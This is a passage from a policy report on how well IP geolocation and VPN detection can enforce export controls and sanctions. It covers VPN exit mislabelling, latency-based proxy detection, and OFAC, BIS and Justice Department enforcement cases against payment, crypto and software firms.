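Participants in the Internet Architecture Board's workshop estimated that operators' own declarations give the right country more than 95% of the time. Iyengar and colleagues nevertheless write that IP geolocation "cannot be relied on for security properties". Both can be true because the accuracy figures mostly describe people who have no reason to mislead anyone. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared at more than one site because these were likely to be VPNs or other shared connections.

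### VPN servers that are not where the label says

VPN companies compete partly on the number of countries they offer. A customer picks a country from a list, and the customer's traffic then goes through an "exit", a server supposedly in that country, whose address the destination sees. Weinberg and colleagues tested 2,269 such servers, which seven companies advertised in 222 countries and territories. At least a third were definitely not in the advertised country, and the team could confidently confirm the advertised location of only about half. One company claimed to have servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City. The servers were actually concentrated in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

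Looking up the addresses in databases would not have revealed this. For one of the seven companies, the measurements supported at most 42% of its claims, but three of the five databases Weinberg and colleagues checked agreed with 99% of them. They suspected, without hard evidence, that the VPN companies had influenced the databases. A year later, the censorship-monitoring project ICLab had the same problem. Its VPN suppliers advertised servers in 216 countries, but its checks could confirm 55 of those countries (*ICLab*, 2019). ICLab rejected doubtful servers as well as false ones, so the suppliers may have had servers in some of the other countries.

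Some VPNs still send traffic out of a different country from the one they claim. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, an IPinfo study by Dowling, Martins and Donnini updated in April 2026, examined about 150,000 exits of 20 popular VPNs and found that 17 of the 20 did this with some of their traffic. A NordVPN exit labelled "Bahamas" replied to a measuring station in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 27 kilometres and back in that time, and the nearest Bahamian island is about 80 kilometres from Miami. NordVPN's "Somalia" exit was in Nice, and ProtonVPN's was in London. VPN companies have ordinary reasons for this, since servers in some countries are expensive, unreliable or at risk of seizure.

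Dowling and colleagues also found roughly 8,000 cases in which widely used databases put an exit in the wrong country, or about one for every 19 exits. On the ordinary connections that Nabi and colleagues tested, the rate was below one in 100. IPinfo sells location data based on measurements and gains from showing that its rivals' data is wrong, but academic researchers have also had trouble confirming where exits are. For *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) used four major VPNs in 14 countries in spring 2025 and checked all 221 exit addresses they received. They rejected 24 because IPinfo's database gave a different country from the advertised one, and another 24 because the exits did not answer a device in the same city within a millisecond. Some correctly labelled exits may have failed that strict test.

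In the earlier example of one rental across five countries, the engineers' login records pointed to country E, where their VPN server appeared to be. But the server could have been in a sixth country. If the VPN company had labelled it as being in E and the database had copied the label, the records would still point to E, even though the traffic might never have passed through E.

### Recognising forwarded traffic

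A cloud provider can still try to find out whether an address belongs to a forwarder, most simply by looking it up in a list. The Tor Project publishes the addresses of Tor's exits, and a company that compiles VPN lists can subscribe to each service, connect to its servers and note the addresses, much as Dowling and colleagues did. Geolocation companies often sell this information along with their location data. A list misses any VPN servers added since its last update and is unlikely to include a private VPN that a firm runs for its own staff.

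The provider can also use registry and routing records to check whether the address belongs to a household broadband company, a mobile operator, a university or a firm that rents out servers. Since people don't usually work from inside a data centre, a login from a server-rental firm's address suggests a forwarder. But the login could equally come from an automated program or from an employee whose company runs its VPN on a rented server.

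A website can detect a VPN by comparing delays, without a list of known addresses. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this, using the example of a user in India who visits a website in the United States through a VPN server in Canada. The website sends a short message to the user's browser and gets an answer after 250 milliseconds, because the message travels through Canada to India and back. The website then sends a "ping", a simple request for a reply, to the IP address it sees. The VPN server in Canada answers the ping in 35 milliseconds. If the user's device were at that address, the two times would be almost the same. The 215-millisecond difference is the time the first message spent travelling between Canada and India.

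The user's browser can't reply before a message arrives, because each message contains a new random number that the reply must repeat. Replying late only widens the gap. Many home connections ignore pings, so CalcuLatency also times the exchange that opens the connection, and it traces the route towards the address, which often gives a usable time even when the address itself doesn't answer.

The gap reveals a relay but not the user's country. In 215 milliseconds a signal could travel 21,500 kilometres and back, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth, so the user could be anywhere. Measuring from more places wouldn't narrow down the location, because every message to the user has to go through the same server in Canada.

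Ramesh and colleagues tried the system on connections they made themselves from four places, through many different VPN products and proxies, and on 283 connections from volunteers in 37 countries. They treated any gap above 50 milliseconds as a sign of a distant relay:

| Type of connection | Tests | Gap above 50 ms | Gap below 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 210 | 2 (false alarms, 0.95%) | 208 |
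| Through a VPN or proxy | 964 | 828 (85.9%) | 136 (14.1%) |

One of the two false alarms was probably a correct detection, because the volunteer's address belonged to iCloud Private Relay, an Apple service that hides its subscribers' IP addresses. Most of the 136 undetected VPN connections used a server near the user, which makes the gap small. Ramesh and colleagues count as misses only the 28 that used a server more than 650 miles (about 1,050 kilometres) away, a miss rate of 2.9%. That is reasonable for a website that wants to catch people pretending to be on another continent. For export controls, the 14.1% rate, which counts all 136, is more relevant because many national borders are much closer than 650 miles. Among the volunteers, who chose their own VPN servers, 36.1% of VPN connections stayed below the threshold.

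A later study, *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025), tested the comparison on ten proxy protocols, several of them designed to be hard to recognise. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the comparison detected more than 70% of proxied traffic for each website. Both sets of results come from forwarders that did not disguise their delays. CalcuLatency assumes that users cannot control how the forwarder handles individual packets, and researchers have since shown that a proxy operator can defeat such comparisons. A large gap between the measured delays is therefore good evidence of a relay, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the customer is connecting directly.

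### Home connections as forwarders

Residential proxies weaken the first two methods. The address belongs to an ordinary broadband company, so the network type doesn't reveal the proxy. Proxy addresses are also hard to list because they are scattered among millions of real households and may be reassigned. Even an accurate list can cause harm, because a service that blocks a proxy address also blocks the household that shares it.

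Ramesh and colleagues cite research on home devices that act as proxies, often without their owners' knowledge. Residential proxies are also sold openly. Singh and colleagues name Bright Data and Oxylabs as commercial suppliers, and researchers have used residential proxies to check whether companies obey European rules on where data must stay.

Comparing delays should in principle detect a residential proxy, because the customer's device is still farther away than the proxy. But CalcuLatency's trials mainly involved commercial VPNs, and 94.2% of their servers answered pings, compared with just over 56% of direct connections. Its detection rates may therefore be lower for residential proxies.

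Police have had most success against networks built on infected computers. In May 2024 the US Justice Department said it had dismantled 911 S5, which sold access to home computers infected through free VPN programs and was linked to more than 19 million IP addresses. The Treasury sanctioned three people behind it. Taking down such a network removes many forwarders at once, but a cloud provider that had accepted logins through them would still need the network's records to learn who had used them.

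### What the action against First VPN achieved

The case of First VPN, also known as 1VPNS, shows how useful such records can be. The service used ordinary VPN technology but was sold mainly to criminals, including ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. French and Dutch authorities led an operation that shut it down on 19 and 20 May 2026, according to Eurojust (2026), the EU agency for judicial cooperation. They dismantled 33 servers, which were in 27 countries according to Tom's Hardware's *Europol's Operation Saffron takes down First VPN service over ransomware attacks*.

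Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle First VPN, used by ransomware actors* (2026) reports that Dutch police had access to First VPN's traffic before investigators closed the service, which had promised its customers that it kept no data on them. More than 5,000 accounts had used it. The investigators also obtained its user database, and Europol, the EU police agency, said that they had shared information on 506 users with other countries and advanced 21 investigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminal VPN Dismantled in Europol Crackdown*. The service itself held the link between its users and their traffic, so investigators did not have to work out users' locations from the exit addresses.

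This took almost four and a half years from December 2021 and depended on the service having something to find. Swedish police visited Mullvad, a mainstream VPN company, in 2023 and left with nothing because it had no customer data to hand over.

In July 2026 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned First VPN and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). The sanctions freeze any assets they have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them, including renting them servers. But Rashevskyi had already used false identities to rent servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.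 Enforcing the ban therefore depends on hosting companies' identity checks. The Treasury also said that VPNs have legitimate uses for privacy and security.

### How much an allowed address proves

The value of an IP check depends on how often forbidden customers appear to be in an allowed country. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 large accounts, and people in a forbidden country run 100 of them, or 1%. Ninety of those 100 accounts show an address in an allowed country because they use a forwarder. Of the other 9,900 accounts, 99% show an allowed address and 1% show a forbidden one, for example because an engineer is travelling or the database is wrong.

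| | Allowed address | Forbidden address | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from the forbidden country | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Run from elsewhere | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,891 | 109 | 10,000 |
| Share run from the forbidden country | 0.91% | 9.2% | 1.00% |

Before the provider checks the address, the chance that a given account is run from the forbidden country is 1%. An allowed address lowers this only to 0.91% (90 of 9,891 accounts), but a forbidden address raises it to about 9% (10 of 109 accounts). The check is therefore informative mainly when it finds a forbidden address. OFAC has penalised payment firms that had forbidden addresses in their records and did not act on them.

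An allowed address would be better evidence if fewer forbidden customers hid their location. If only 20 of the 100 forbidden accounts used a forwarder, the chance that an account with an allowed address is forbidden would fall to 0.20%. But customers who would lose access to thousands of chips if the provider knew their location have an unusually strong reason to hide it. Of the 109 accounts that show a forbidden address, 99 are innocent, so a forbidden address justifies asking the customer questions but not closing the account automatically.

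### The cost of blocking every forwarder

A provider could refuse all forwarded traffic because it reveals so little, but that would also block innocent customers. In the invented example, suppose that 4,900 of the innocent accounts with an allowed address also use a VPN because their companies require it for security. The provider would then block 4,990 accounts to stop 90, or about 54 innocent customers for each forbidden one.

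Many people also use forwarders without thinking of themselves as hiding. *How internet applications geolocate users and why it needs a rethink* (2025) lists Apple's iCloud Private Relay and Cloudflare's Warp, a VPN-like service, among products that forward users' traffic. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which most VPN users gave privacy and security as their reasons, and warn against using their own system to penalise all proxy use. Some privacy services publish geofeeds that preserve the user's general location, so a provider may still get the right country from a forwarded login.

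Unlike a website with millions of visitors, a provider of large AI workloads has few enough large customers to ask each one which VPN its staff use. It can then record those VPNs' addresses and question logins that come through any other VPN, proxy or relay. A login through the customer's own VPN is better evidence of who an engineer works for than a login from a home address, because the VPN requires the company's credentials, but it doesn't show which country the engineer is in.

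## What happened when payment firms relied on identity and IP checks?

US sanctions bar payment firms, brokers and cryptocurrency companies from serving people in certain places, so many of them check customers' identities and IP addresses. When these checks failed, the company's own files usually contained evidence of where its users were. OFAC, the Treasury agency that enforces the sanctions, has published settlements describing such failures. These settlements are good evidence of how the checks fail inside a company, but much weaker evidence of how well they work against someone who carefully hides their identity or location.

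American companies may not provide most services to people in Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Crimea or the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Similar bans covered Sudan until 2017 and Syria until 2025. OFAC doesn't have to show that a company knew about a forbidden transaction, but the company's conduct makes a large difference to what it pays. If the company reported the problem itself and the case was not "egregious", OFAC's word for the most serious conduct, the calculation starts at half the value of the transactions. If the case was egregious and the company did not come forward, it starts at the legal maximum. OFAC then adjusts the figure for such things as cooperation and improvements to the company's controls. (It moved these penalty rules to a new part of its regulations in September 2026, a change that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as recording existing practice.)

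The ten settlements below all involve users in forbidden places. OFAC calls each forbidden transaction an "apparent violation" because a settlement ends the case without a formal finding.

| Company and year of settlement | Period | Apparent violations | Settlement | What showed where the users were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, 2020 | Mar 2015 – Dec 2019 | 183 | $98,830 | IP addresses logged for security |
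| BitPay, 2021 | June 2013 – Sept 2018 | 2,102 | $507,375 | Invoice details and IP addresses |
| Tango Card, 2022 | Sept 2016 – Sept 2021 | 27,720 | $116,049 | Email addresses, then IP addresses |
| Kraken, 2022 | Oct 2015 – June 2019 | 826 | $362,159 | IP addresses after sign-up |
| daVinci Payments, 2023 | Nov 2017 – July 2022 | 12,391 | $206,213 | IP addresses, and email addresses for 13 |
| Binance, 2023 | Aug 2017 – Oct 2022 | 1,667,153 | $968,618,825 | Identity documents, phone numbers and IP addresses |
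| Interactive Brokers, 2025 | July 2016 – Jan 2024 | 12,367 | $11,832,136 | IP addresses, sometimes with further research |
| ShapeShift, 2025 | Dec 2016 – Oct 2018 | 17,183 | $750,000 | IP addresses |
| Exodus, 2025 | Oct 2017 – Jan 2019 | 254 | $3,103,360 | Users told the support staff |
| TradeStation, 2026 | June 2021 – June 2022 | 481 | $1,110,661 | IP addresses of past trades |

### Addresses that nobody screened

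ShapeShift let people swap one cryptocurrency for another. Users named the two currencies, certified that the money was theirs and said where to send the result. Their IP addresses were the only information ShapeShift collected that indicated their location, and OFAC (2025) found that it had no programme for screening users or transactions. Users in Iran made 16,839 of the 17,183 forbidden exchanges. ShapeShift began refusing IP addresses from sanctioned countries only after OFAC subpoenaed it for information. The penalty calculation started at $39.5 million, but ShapeShift paid $750,000 because by then it had closed and had little money.

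(ShapeShift was a Swiss company on paper. OFAC treated it as American because its managers ran it from Denver, much as the new US rule on rented chips looks at where a company has its headquarters.)

Two earlier cases are similar. BitGo, which provides cryptocurrency wallets, settled with OFAC (2020) over 183 transactions. It recorded users' IP addresses to keep logins secure but did not use them for sanctions screening, according to Hunton's *A NEW YEAR’S TALE OF CAUTION*. BitPay processes cryptocurrency payments for shops. It checked the shops, but OFAC (2021) found that it did not screen the location data it held about their buyers. BitPay began collecting buyers' IP addresses only in November 2017, more than four years into the period at issue, so the evidence for the earlier transactions must have come from the invoices, where some buyers had given contact details in a sanctioned country.

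Cloud providers also log the IP address of each login, and they can make BitGo's mistake if the security team keeps the addresses but the compliance team never checks them. Checking them requires no new technology or extra customer information, but it catches only customers whose real location is already in the logs.

### A check made only once

Kraken, an American cryptocurrency exchange, checked IP addresses only when somebody opened an account. After that, it compared customers with the sanctions lists every day but did not check where they were. According to OFAC (2022), people who had opened accounts outside sanctioned countries later made 826 transactions, worth about $1.7 million, while they appeared to be in Iran. They may have moved there, been visiting or hidden their location when they signed up, and an IP address alone could not show which. Kraken reported itself, began blocking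 addresses automatically and agreed to spend another $100,000 on its controls.

Mondaq's *OFAC–Exodus Settlement* notes that OFAC's 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies calls for blocking by IP address wherever one is available, and for tools that detect improbable logins, such as an account that logs in from Toronto at 9 a.m. and from Tehran at 10 a.m. Login checks also matter for rented chips, because a rental can last for months while the engineers who log in change.

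### When identity papers and IP addresses disagree

Interactive Brokers, a large online stockbroker in Connecticut, had both identity checks and IP blocking throughout the years in question. Even so, more than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea made nearly 12,000 transactions between 2016 and 2021. OFAC (2025) found that the vast majority of them had given identity information showing that they lived somewhere permitted. (The other apparent violations, nearly 400, concerned matters such as transfers to sanctioned Russian banks.)

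The company found these customers in a review it began on its own initiative in 2018. It identified some from their IP addresses and others by following up on the address with business databases and internet searches.

The company's IP blocking should have stopped these users earlier. A software bug let some people in Iran, Cuba and Syria use the desktop and mobile applications, and the company did not test the block adequately. Crimea was missing from its list of blocked places until May 2019, more than four years after the United States imposed sanctions on the region. Sevastopol, a major Crimean city, was missing for another two years. Standard lists of Ukraine's regions give Sevastopol its own code, which may be why the company overlooked it. The company also relied on outside brokers' promises not to introduce new clients from Crimea.

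A customer's identity documents and IP address can point to different countries and both be right, because people are not always where they live. Someone who lives in Dubai, for example, may trade while visiting her parents in Tehran. Binance, then the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, let customers trade from IP addresses in sanctioned countries as long as their identity documents came from elsewhere, and OFAC (2023) counted this against the company.

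The new rule on rented chips is based on where a company is headquartered, so such a conflict would mainly be a reason to check whether the account belongs to the company named on it.

### Checks that stopped at the direct customer

Tango Card, a Seattle company, delivers electronic gift cards that businesses give to their staff and customers. It checked the businesses but not the recipients, although it had their email addresses, recorded IP addresses when people redeemed their cards, and used geolocation tools against fraud. In February 2021 a client noticed that some recipients' email addresses ended in the country codes of sanctioned places, such as ".ir" for Iran. Tango Card then searched its database. OFAC (2022) put the total at 27,720 cards, worth $386,829, sent to people with email or IP addresses linked to Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea or Crimea.

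Tango Card's position was similar to that of a cloud provider that sells through a reseller. OFAC wrote in its comment on the case that contracts requiring customers to follow sanctions rules can reduce the risk but do not remove the need for other controls. This is also relevant to the contract changes that lawyers expect under the new chip rule.

A second gift-card case concerns information that customers supply themselves. daVinci Payments, an Illinois company that manages prepaid reward cards, asked each recipient for a name, postal address and email address, and its website would not accept a postal address in a sanctioned country. OFAC (2023) reports that the company still redeemed cards 12,378 times for users whose IP addresses were in Iran, Syria, Cuba or Crimea. Those users must have entered an address somewhere else, and the form checked only what they typed.

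Tango Card and daVinci could at least see recipients' IP addresses, because the recipients visited their websites. A cloud provider can see the IP addresses of an end customer's engineers only if they connect to it directly.

### Blocks that stopped working

TradeStation, an online stockbroker in Florida, had two layers of IP blocking, and both stopped working on its mobile app without the company noticing (OFAC, 2026). A firewall refused connections from sanctioned places, and a second control checked the user's IP address again at login.

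The second layer failed first, in April 2018, when TradeStation introduced new software for the mobile app that ran on a server in the United States. The server in effect acted as a proxy, so the second layer checked its address instead of the user's, and every mobile user appeared to be in the United States. A cloud provider could have the same problem if a reseller's customers logged in through the reseller's own website, because the provider's geolocation might then correctly locate the reseller's server but reveal nothing about the user.

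On 21 June 2021 an employee switched off the firewall's blocking to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. For almost a year, people in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade on the mobile app. The second layer still worked on the web version.

TradeStation's two ways of checking its IP block also failed. It had built a tool that imitated logins from sanctioned places, but its internet and cloud suppliers were stopping these test logins before they reached its systems, so the tests could not show whether its own block worked. It dropped the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it. It also paid an outside service to send its compliance staff a daily report of blocked attempts. That subscription lapsed after an employee failed to renew it, and the staff did nothing about the missing reports for more than eight months. OFAC had already sent TradeStation a warning letter in 2021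 about other faults in its IP blocking.

The company discovered the failures in June 2022, checked the IP addresses of past trades and found the 481 violations. The trades were worth $4.4 million and had earned the company less than $2,000. Because TradeStation reported the violations itself and OFAC did not judge the case egregious, OFAC started its penalty calculation at half the value of the trades, and then halved that figure.

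### Staff who pointed blocked users to VPNs

Exodus, a Nebraska company, makes wallet software that lets people trade on outside cryptocurrency exchanges. In April 2018 one of these exchanges announced changes to its services to comply with US rules, then began blocking Iranian IP addresses. Exodus's support staff soon received many messages from users in Iran who could no longer trade. According to OFAC (2025), on 12 occasions staff explained that sanctions or US law were the reason but still recommended a VPN.

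OFAC judged those 12 occasions egregious. They accounted for about $4.5 million of the $4.8 million starting point for the penalty, which shows how much weight OFAC gives to knowledge. The other 242 apparent violations consisted of support for users who had told Exodus they were in Iran, so identifying them didn't require geolocation.

The exchange's own records may have made the block look effective. It refused users from Iran, and some later came back with IP addresses in other countries. Unless the exchange connected the two visits, it would have counted the first as a successful block and the second as an ordinary customer. OFAC concluded that the VPN advice did let users back in, and one Exodus employee wrote that a few Iranian customers had reported success, but this evidence exists only because the users asked for help in writing.

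Binance adopted a policy in October 2018 that barred new users from sanctioned countries, but senior managers knew that such users remained and allowed it. An engineer warned that people who had failed the identity check could still trade if they changed their IP address with a VPN. In 2019, while the company prepared to block Americans from its main exchange, the chief executive wanted a notice that would prompt them to use VPNs without explicitly telling them to. Keeping Americans on the exchange mattered for sanctions because the violations were trades that Binance's system had matched between Americans and people in sanctioned places. OFAC's settlement agreement lists 1,205,784 trades with people in Iran, worth almost $600 million of the $706 million total.

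Binance also misled outsiders about its controls. In June 2018 its head of compliance falsely told a financial institution, on an anti-money-laundering form, that the company used IP blocking to refuse business from sanctioned countries. A chip seller that asks a data centre about its customer checks, as the new US rule requires, relies on the same kind of self-reported answer.

### Who is missing from these cases

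OFAC publishes few cases. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts 17 public enforcement actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Many actions have nothing to do with users' locations. For example, Bank of America's $11.7 million settlement in October 2026 involved payments through sanctioned banks, late updates to watchlists and human error, according to Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026). OFAC also handles some failures privately, and the public knows about the warning letter it sent TradeStation only because the company failed again.

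Companies whose blocking worked have no reason to appear in such a record, so the ten cases can't show how often blocking fails. The cases also over-represent companies that keep good records. At least five of the ten companies reported themselves, which required stored addresses and someone willing to search them. A company that deleted its login records every month might have served just as many people in Iran but would have found little to report.

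The same bias affects which users appear in settlements. Suppose 1,000 people in a sanctioned country use a platform that has no IP block, 600 from their real addresses and 400 through a VPN. A later search of the stored addresses finds only the 600, so only they appear in the settlement. Now suppose the company starts blocking, and 300 of the 600 return through VPNs. The next search finds nobody, just as it would if the block had stopped everyone, but 700 people in the country are still using the platform.

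The daVinci case comes closest to a count of what an IP check misses. After the company had found 12,378 redemptions by IP address and begun blocking, it found 13 more from email addresses with the country codes of sanctioned places. The IP check may have missed many more than these 13, which are only 0.1% of the total, because most people in Iran may well use an ordinary international email service. If one in 100 of daVinci's sanctioned users had an email address with such a country code, the IP check would have missed about 1,300 redemptions. People who hide their IP address are probably also less likely to use such an email address, which would make the true number higher. OFAC doesn't say what the proportion was or how the users behind the 13 redemptions connected, so the real figure is unknown.

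TradeStation's mistake gives a rough idea of what a working block prevents. The firewall would presumably have stopped the 481 trades, since the company later found them from their IP addresses. That is a real benefit for almost no lost revenue. But the figure excludes anyone who was already using a VPN to get past the firewall before June 2021, because they had no reason to stop when the firewall went down and their IP addresses would not have revealed where they were.

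OFAC's penalties also depend largely on whether a company used the information it had. OFAC said that ShapeShift, BitPay, Tango Card and daVinci had reason to know where their users were, or enough data to find out. None of the ten cases was based mainly on a user whose VPN the company had no way to notice. For now, a company can satisfy OFAC and still serve many people who hide their location. OFAC may be starting to expect more, because its comments on TradeStation mention VPN-detection software among the controls that companies may need.

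None of these releases states how many users a company turned away or how many of them returned by another route. Companies could count the users they turn away. TradeStation's daily reports listed blocked attempts, and Interactive Brokers has since built a tool to watch for repeated attempts from sanctioned places. Counting those who returned is harder, but a company could look for accounts that tried to log in from a blocked IP address and soon afterwards logged in from another country. Publishing both figures would reveal more about how well IP blocking works than another settlement would.

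Most of the users in these cases also had little at stake. The average Tango Card gift card was worth $14 and the average BitPay purchase was $61, and many people would not bother to set up a VPN for such small amounts. The share of users who exposed their real IP address to a gift-card company is therefore a poor guide to how many customers renting thousands of AI chips would expose theirs to a cloud provider.

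## What happened when exporters of controlled software relied on them?

Exporters of controlled software have used address checks since at least 1996, when the US government wrote one into its export rules. Later enforcement cases against software companies show how these checks work when customers buy through resellers or front companies. One of these cases also gives a minimum number of downloads that got past an IP block. The payment cases include no such figure.

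### Encryption downloads in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States controlled most strong encryption as a munition. The Commerce Department took over the civilian products on 30 December under *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Sending such software anywhere except Canada generally required a licence. Because people abroad could download software from a public website, the rule treated posting it there as an export unless the publisher took "precautions adequate" to keep it in the country.

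A program or a person had to check the address of every computer that requested the software and verify that the computer was in the United States. The publisher's system also had to tell recipients that they could not export the software without a licence, and recipients had to confirm that they understood. A publisher needed the bureau's written approval to take other precautions.

The rule did not specify how to work out a computer's location from its address. It also applied to the computer's location, which could differ from the user's. A student in Paris would have passed by requesting the file through an account on a university computer in Boston. Only the promise about exports would then have kept the student from copying the file to France.

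The required precautions did not include logging requests or reporting refusals, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many copies left the country. The software could also leave lawfully as source code printed in a book, which the rule did not control. In 1997 the company behind PGP, a popular encryption program, published the program's source code as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and rebuilt the program. The spread of strong encryption abroad is therefore poor evidence of how often the address check failed.

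The bureau loosened the controls in January 2000 with its *Revisions to Encryption Items*. *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, a copy kept by the American privacy group EPIC, shows that retail products and much source code no longer needed download screening. The current check, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, is aimed at foreign government users instead. For certain products, the publisher checks whether computers outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have addresses that belong to a foreign government, such as those ending in ".gouv" or ".mil". Recipients must also confirm that the software is not for a government user.

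The IP check was originally used to find out where a computer was, but is now used to find out who it belongs to. It will catch an official who downloads the software at the ministry. It would miss the same official at home, where the broadband address would look like any other household's.

### SAP's fourteen hidden customers

SAP, a German company that makes software for running large businesses, did not block downloads by IP address until 2015. Some of its products were in the same export category as the encryption software in the 1996 rule, but its legal trouble came from the US embargo on Iran. Customers installed the software on their own computers and returned to SAP's online portals for upgrades and patches. The files came from SAP's servers or those of an American content delivery company.

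SAP admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department (2021) that users in Iran made 25,354 downloads between 2010 and 2017. Thirty-one customers, mostly multinationals with lawful business in other countries, made 720 of them. The other 24,634 went through 14 Iranian-controlled front companies registered outside Iran. These companies bought the software from SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia.

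SAP's internal auditors had reported in 2006 that the company was not identifying the countries its software went to, and they recommended tools to locate users. Later audits found the same gap, and SAP's executive board heard about it in 2010, according to OFAC (2021). In 2014 the auditors specifically recommended IP geolocation. SAP began blocking addresses in July 2015 and asked the delivery company to screen every download. The delivery company had been able to do this for years but had done it only intermittently.

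Some of the front companies got past the new block by making their downloads appear to come from a permitted country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to SAP SE*. BIS does not say how many downloads got through, but its list of sales implies at least 828. Three of the 14 front companies first bought SAP software after the block began in July 2015, and BIS attributes 325, 222 and 281 downloads to them. The real number is probably much higher, because most of the other front companies were still customers, but BIS does not split their downloads by date. The largest single sale, a licence for $1.35 million, came in September 2016, 14 months after the block began.

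IP blocking was better suited to the multinationals, whose staff had less reason to hide their location, but these companies accounted for less than 3% of the downloads.

SAP's investigators used stored IP addresses to confirm that people in Iran had downloaded its software, but they needed other evidence to identify the front companies. Whistleblowers had been reporting sales to Iranian fronts since 2011, and some resellers advertised their Iranian connections on their websites. SAP did not investigate properly until late 2017, when it sent examiners to the resellers to interview staff and review financial records. Senior managers at its Dubai subsidiary already knew the software was for use in Iran.

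From 2011, SAP bought several American companies that provide business software over the internet, including Ariba, which handles purchasing, and SuccessFactors, which handles personnel records. Reviews before and after the purchases found weak export controls, and some of the companies had no sanctions checks at all. SAP let them run separately and without IP blocking, and about 2,360 people in Iran used their services. OFAC found that the subsidiaries had sold subscriptions to customers outside Iran, which then gave access to people inside it. Even an accurate identity check on the customer could have missed these users. IP blocking would have stopped those who connected without hiding their location.

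SAP reported the violations itself. It gave up $5.14 million in revenue to the Justice Department and paid BIS a $3.29 million penalty. OFAC settled for $2.13 million but counted the other payments towards that sum, so SAP owed OFAC nothing. OFAC counted sales instead of downloads, so it listed only 190 apparent violations: 13 sales of software licences, 169 of maintenance and eight of cloud subscriptions.

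SAP spent more than $27 million fixing its controls, over three times what it paid the government, according to the Justice Department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*. It deactivated thousands of cloud users in Iran, cut off resellers that had sold to Iranian companies and made newly acquired companies adopt IP blocking. It also hired an outside auditor to review resellers' proposed sales, which addresses the front companies more directly than IP blocking does.

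### Microsoft and the names it did not recognise

IP geolocation would have been less useful to Microsoft, because most of its forbidden customers were in Russia, where it could lawfully do business with others. OFAC (2023) found that Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries had sold software or provided related services to sanctioned customers 1,339 times between 2012 and 2019. Of these apparent violations, 1,252 came under the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and the other 87 concerned Cuba, Iran or Syria. Microsoft could refuse a customer because its address was in Crimea, but it needed to know the name and owners of a customer in Moscow to tell whether sanctions applied.

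Microsoft's way of selling made that difficult. Its Russian subsidiary found customers and helped negotiate bulk deals, but a reseller agreed the final price and signed the supply contract. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary then billed the reseller. In some sales programmes, resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the end customer, and Microsoft did not obtain it elsewhere.

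Even when Microsoft had the information, its screening could miss a sanctioned customer. The screening did not combine a name in one database with an address or tax number in another. It compared names with OFAC's sanctions list but missed unlisted companies that were 50 percent or more owned by sanctioned parties. It also did not match names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, which many customers in Russia and China had entered. Microsoft was also slow to recheck existing customers when OFAC added names to the list.

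Some employees in Russia got around the screening. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned oil and gas contractor, they placed orders for it under a pseudonym. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes a less obvious method, which employees used because United Shipbuilding Corporation, a builder of Russian warships, was on the Entity List. They added licences to agreements with affiliates that were not listed. The affiliates were real customers and would have passed an identity check, but the increase in the number of licences was the warning sign.

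Microsoft paid the two agencies a combined $3.33 million over sales and services worth $12.1 million. It had discovered the violations in its own review of past sales and reported them. It then began screening customers continuously and set up a team of investigators who together work in 16 languages. It also closed the sanctioned customers' accounts and deactivated the licence keys they needed to activate Microsoft's programs.

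### What the local office knew

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design software, had a Chinese subsidiary that dealt directly with its customer. The subsidiary still kept selling to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, for more than five years after the US government put the university on the Entity List in February 2015. The account was in the name of "Central South CAD Center".

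The centre's address in Cadence's customer database was 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* says that no such address exists but that 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Cadence employees had installed equipment there. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Some of the staff involved earned commission on sales.

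Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in 2020, when a change in the export rules led them to examine customers more closely. By then the subsidiary had made 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million, far more than SAP or Microsoft paid. Unlike Cadence, which did not report itself to the Justice Department, those two companies had reported themselves to the agencies that penalised them.

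Gaps in Cadence's systems also let three other companies, including Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, keep downloading its software after they were added to the Entity List. The downloads continued until 2021, although Cadence had stopped doing business with the companies. They could not use most of the programs because they never received the licence keys, a separate control that limited the damage.

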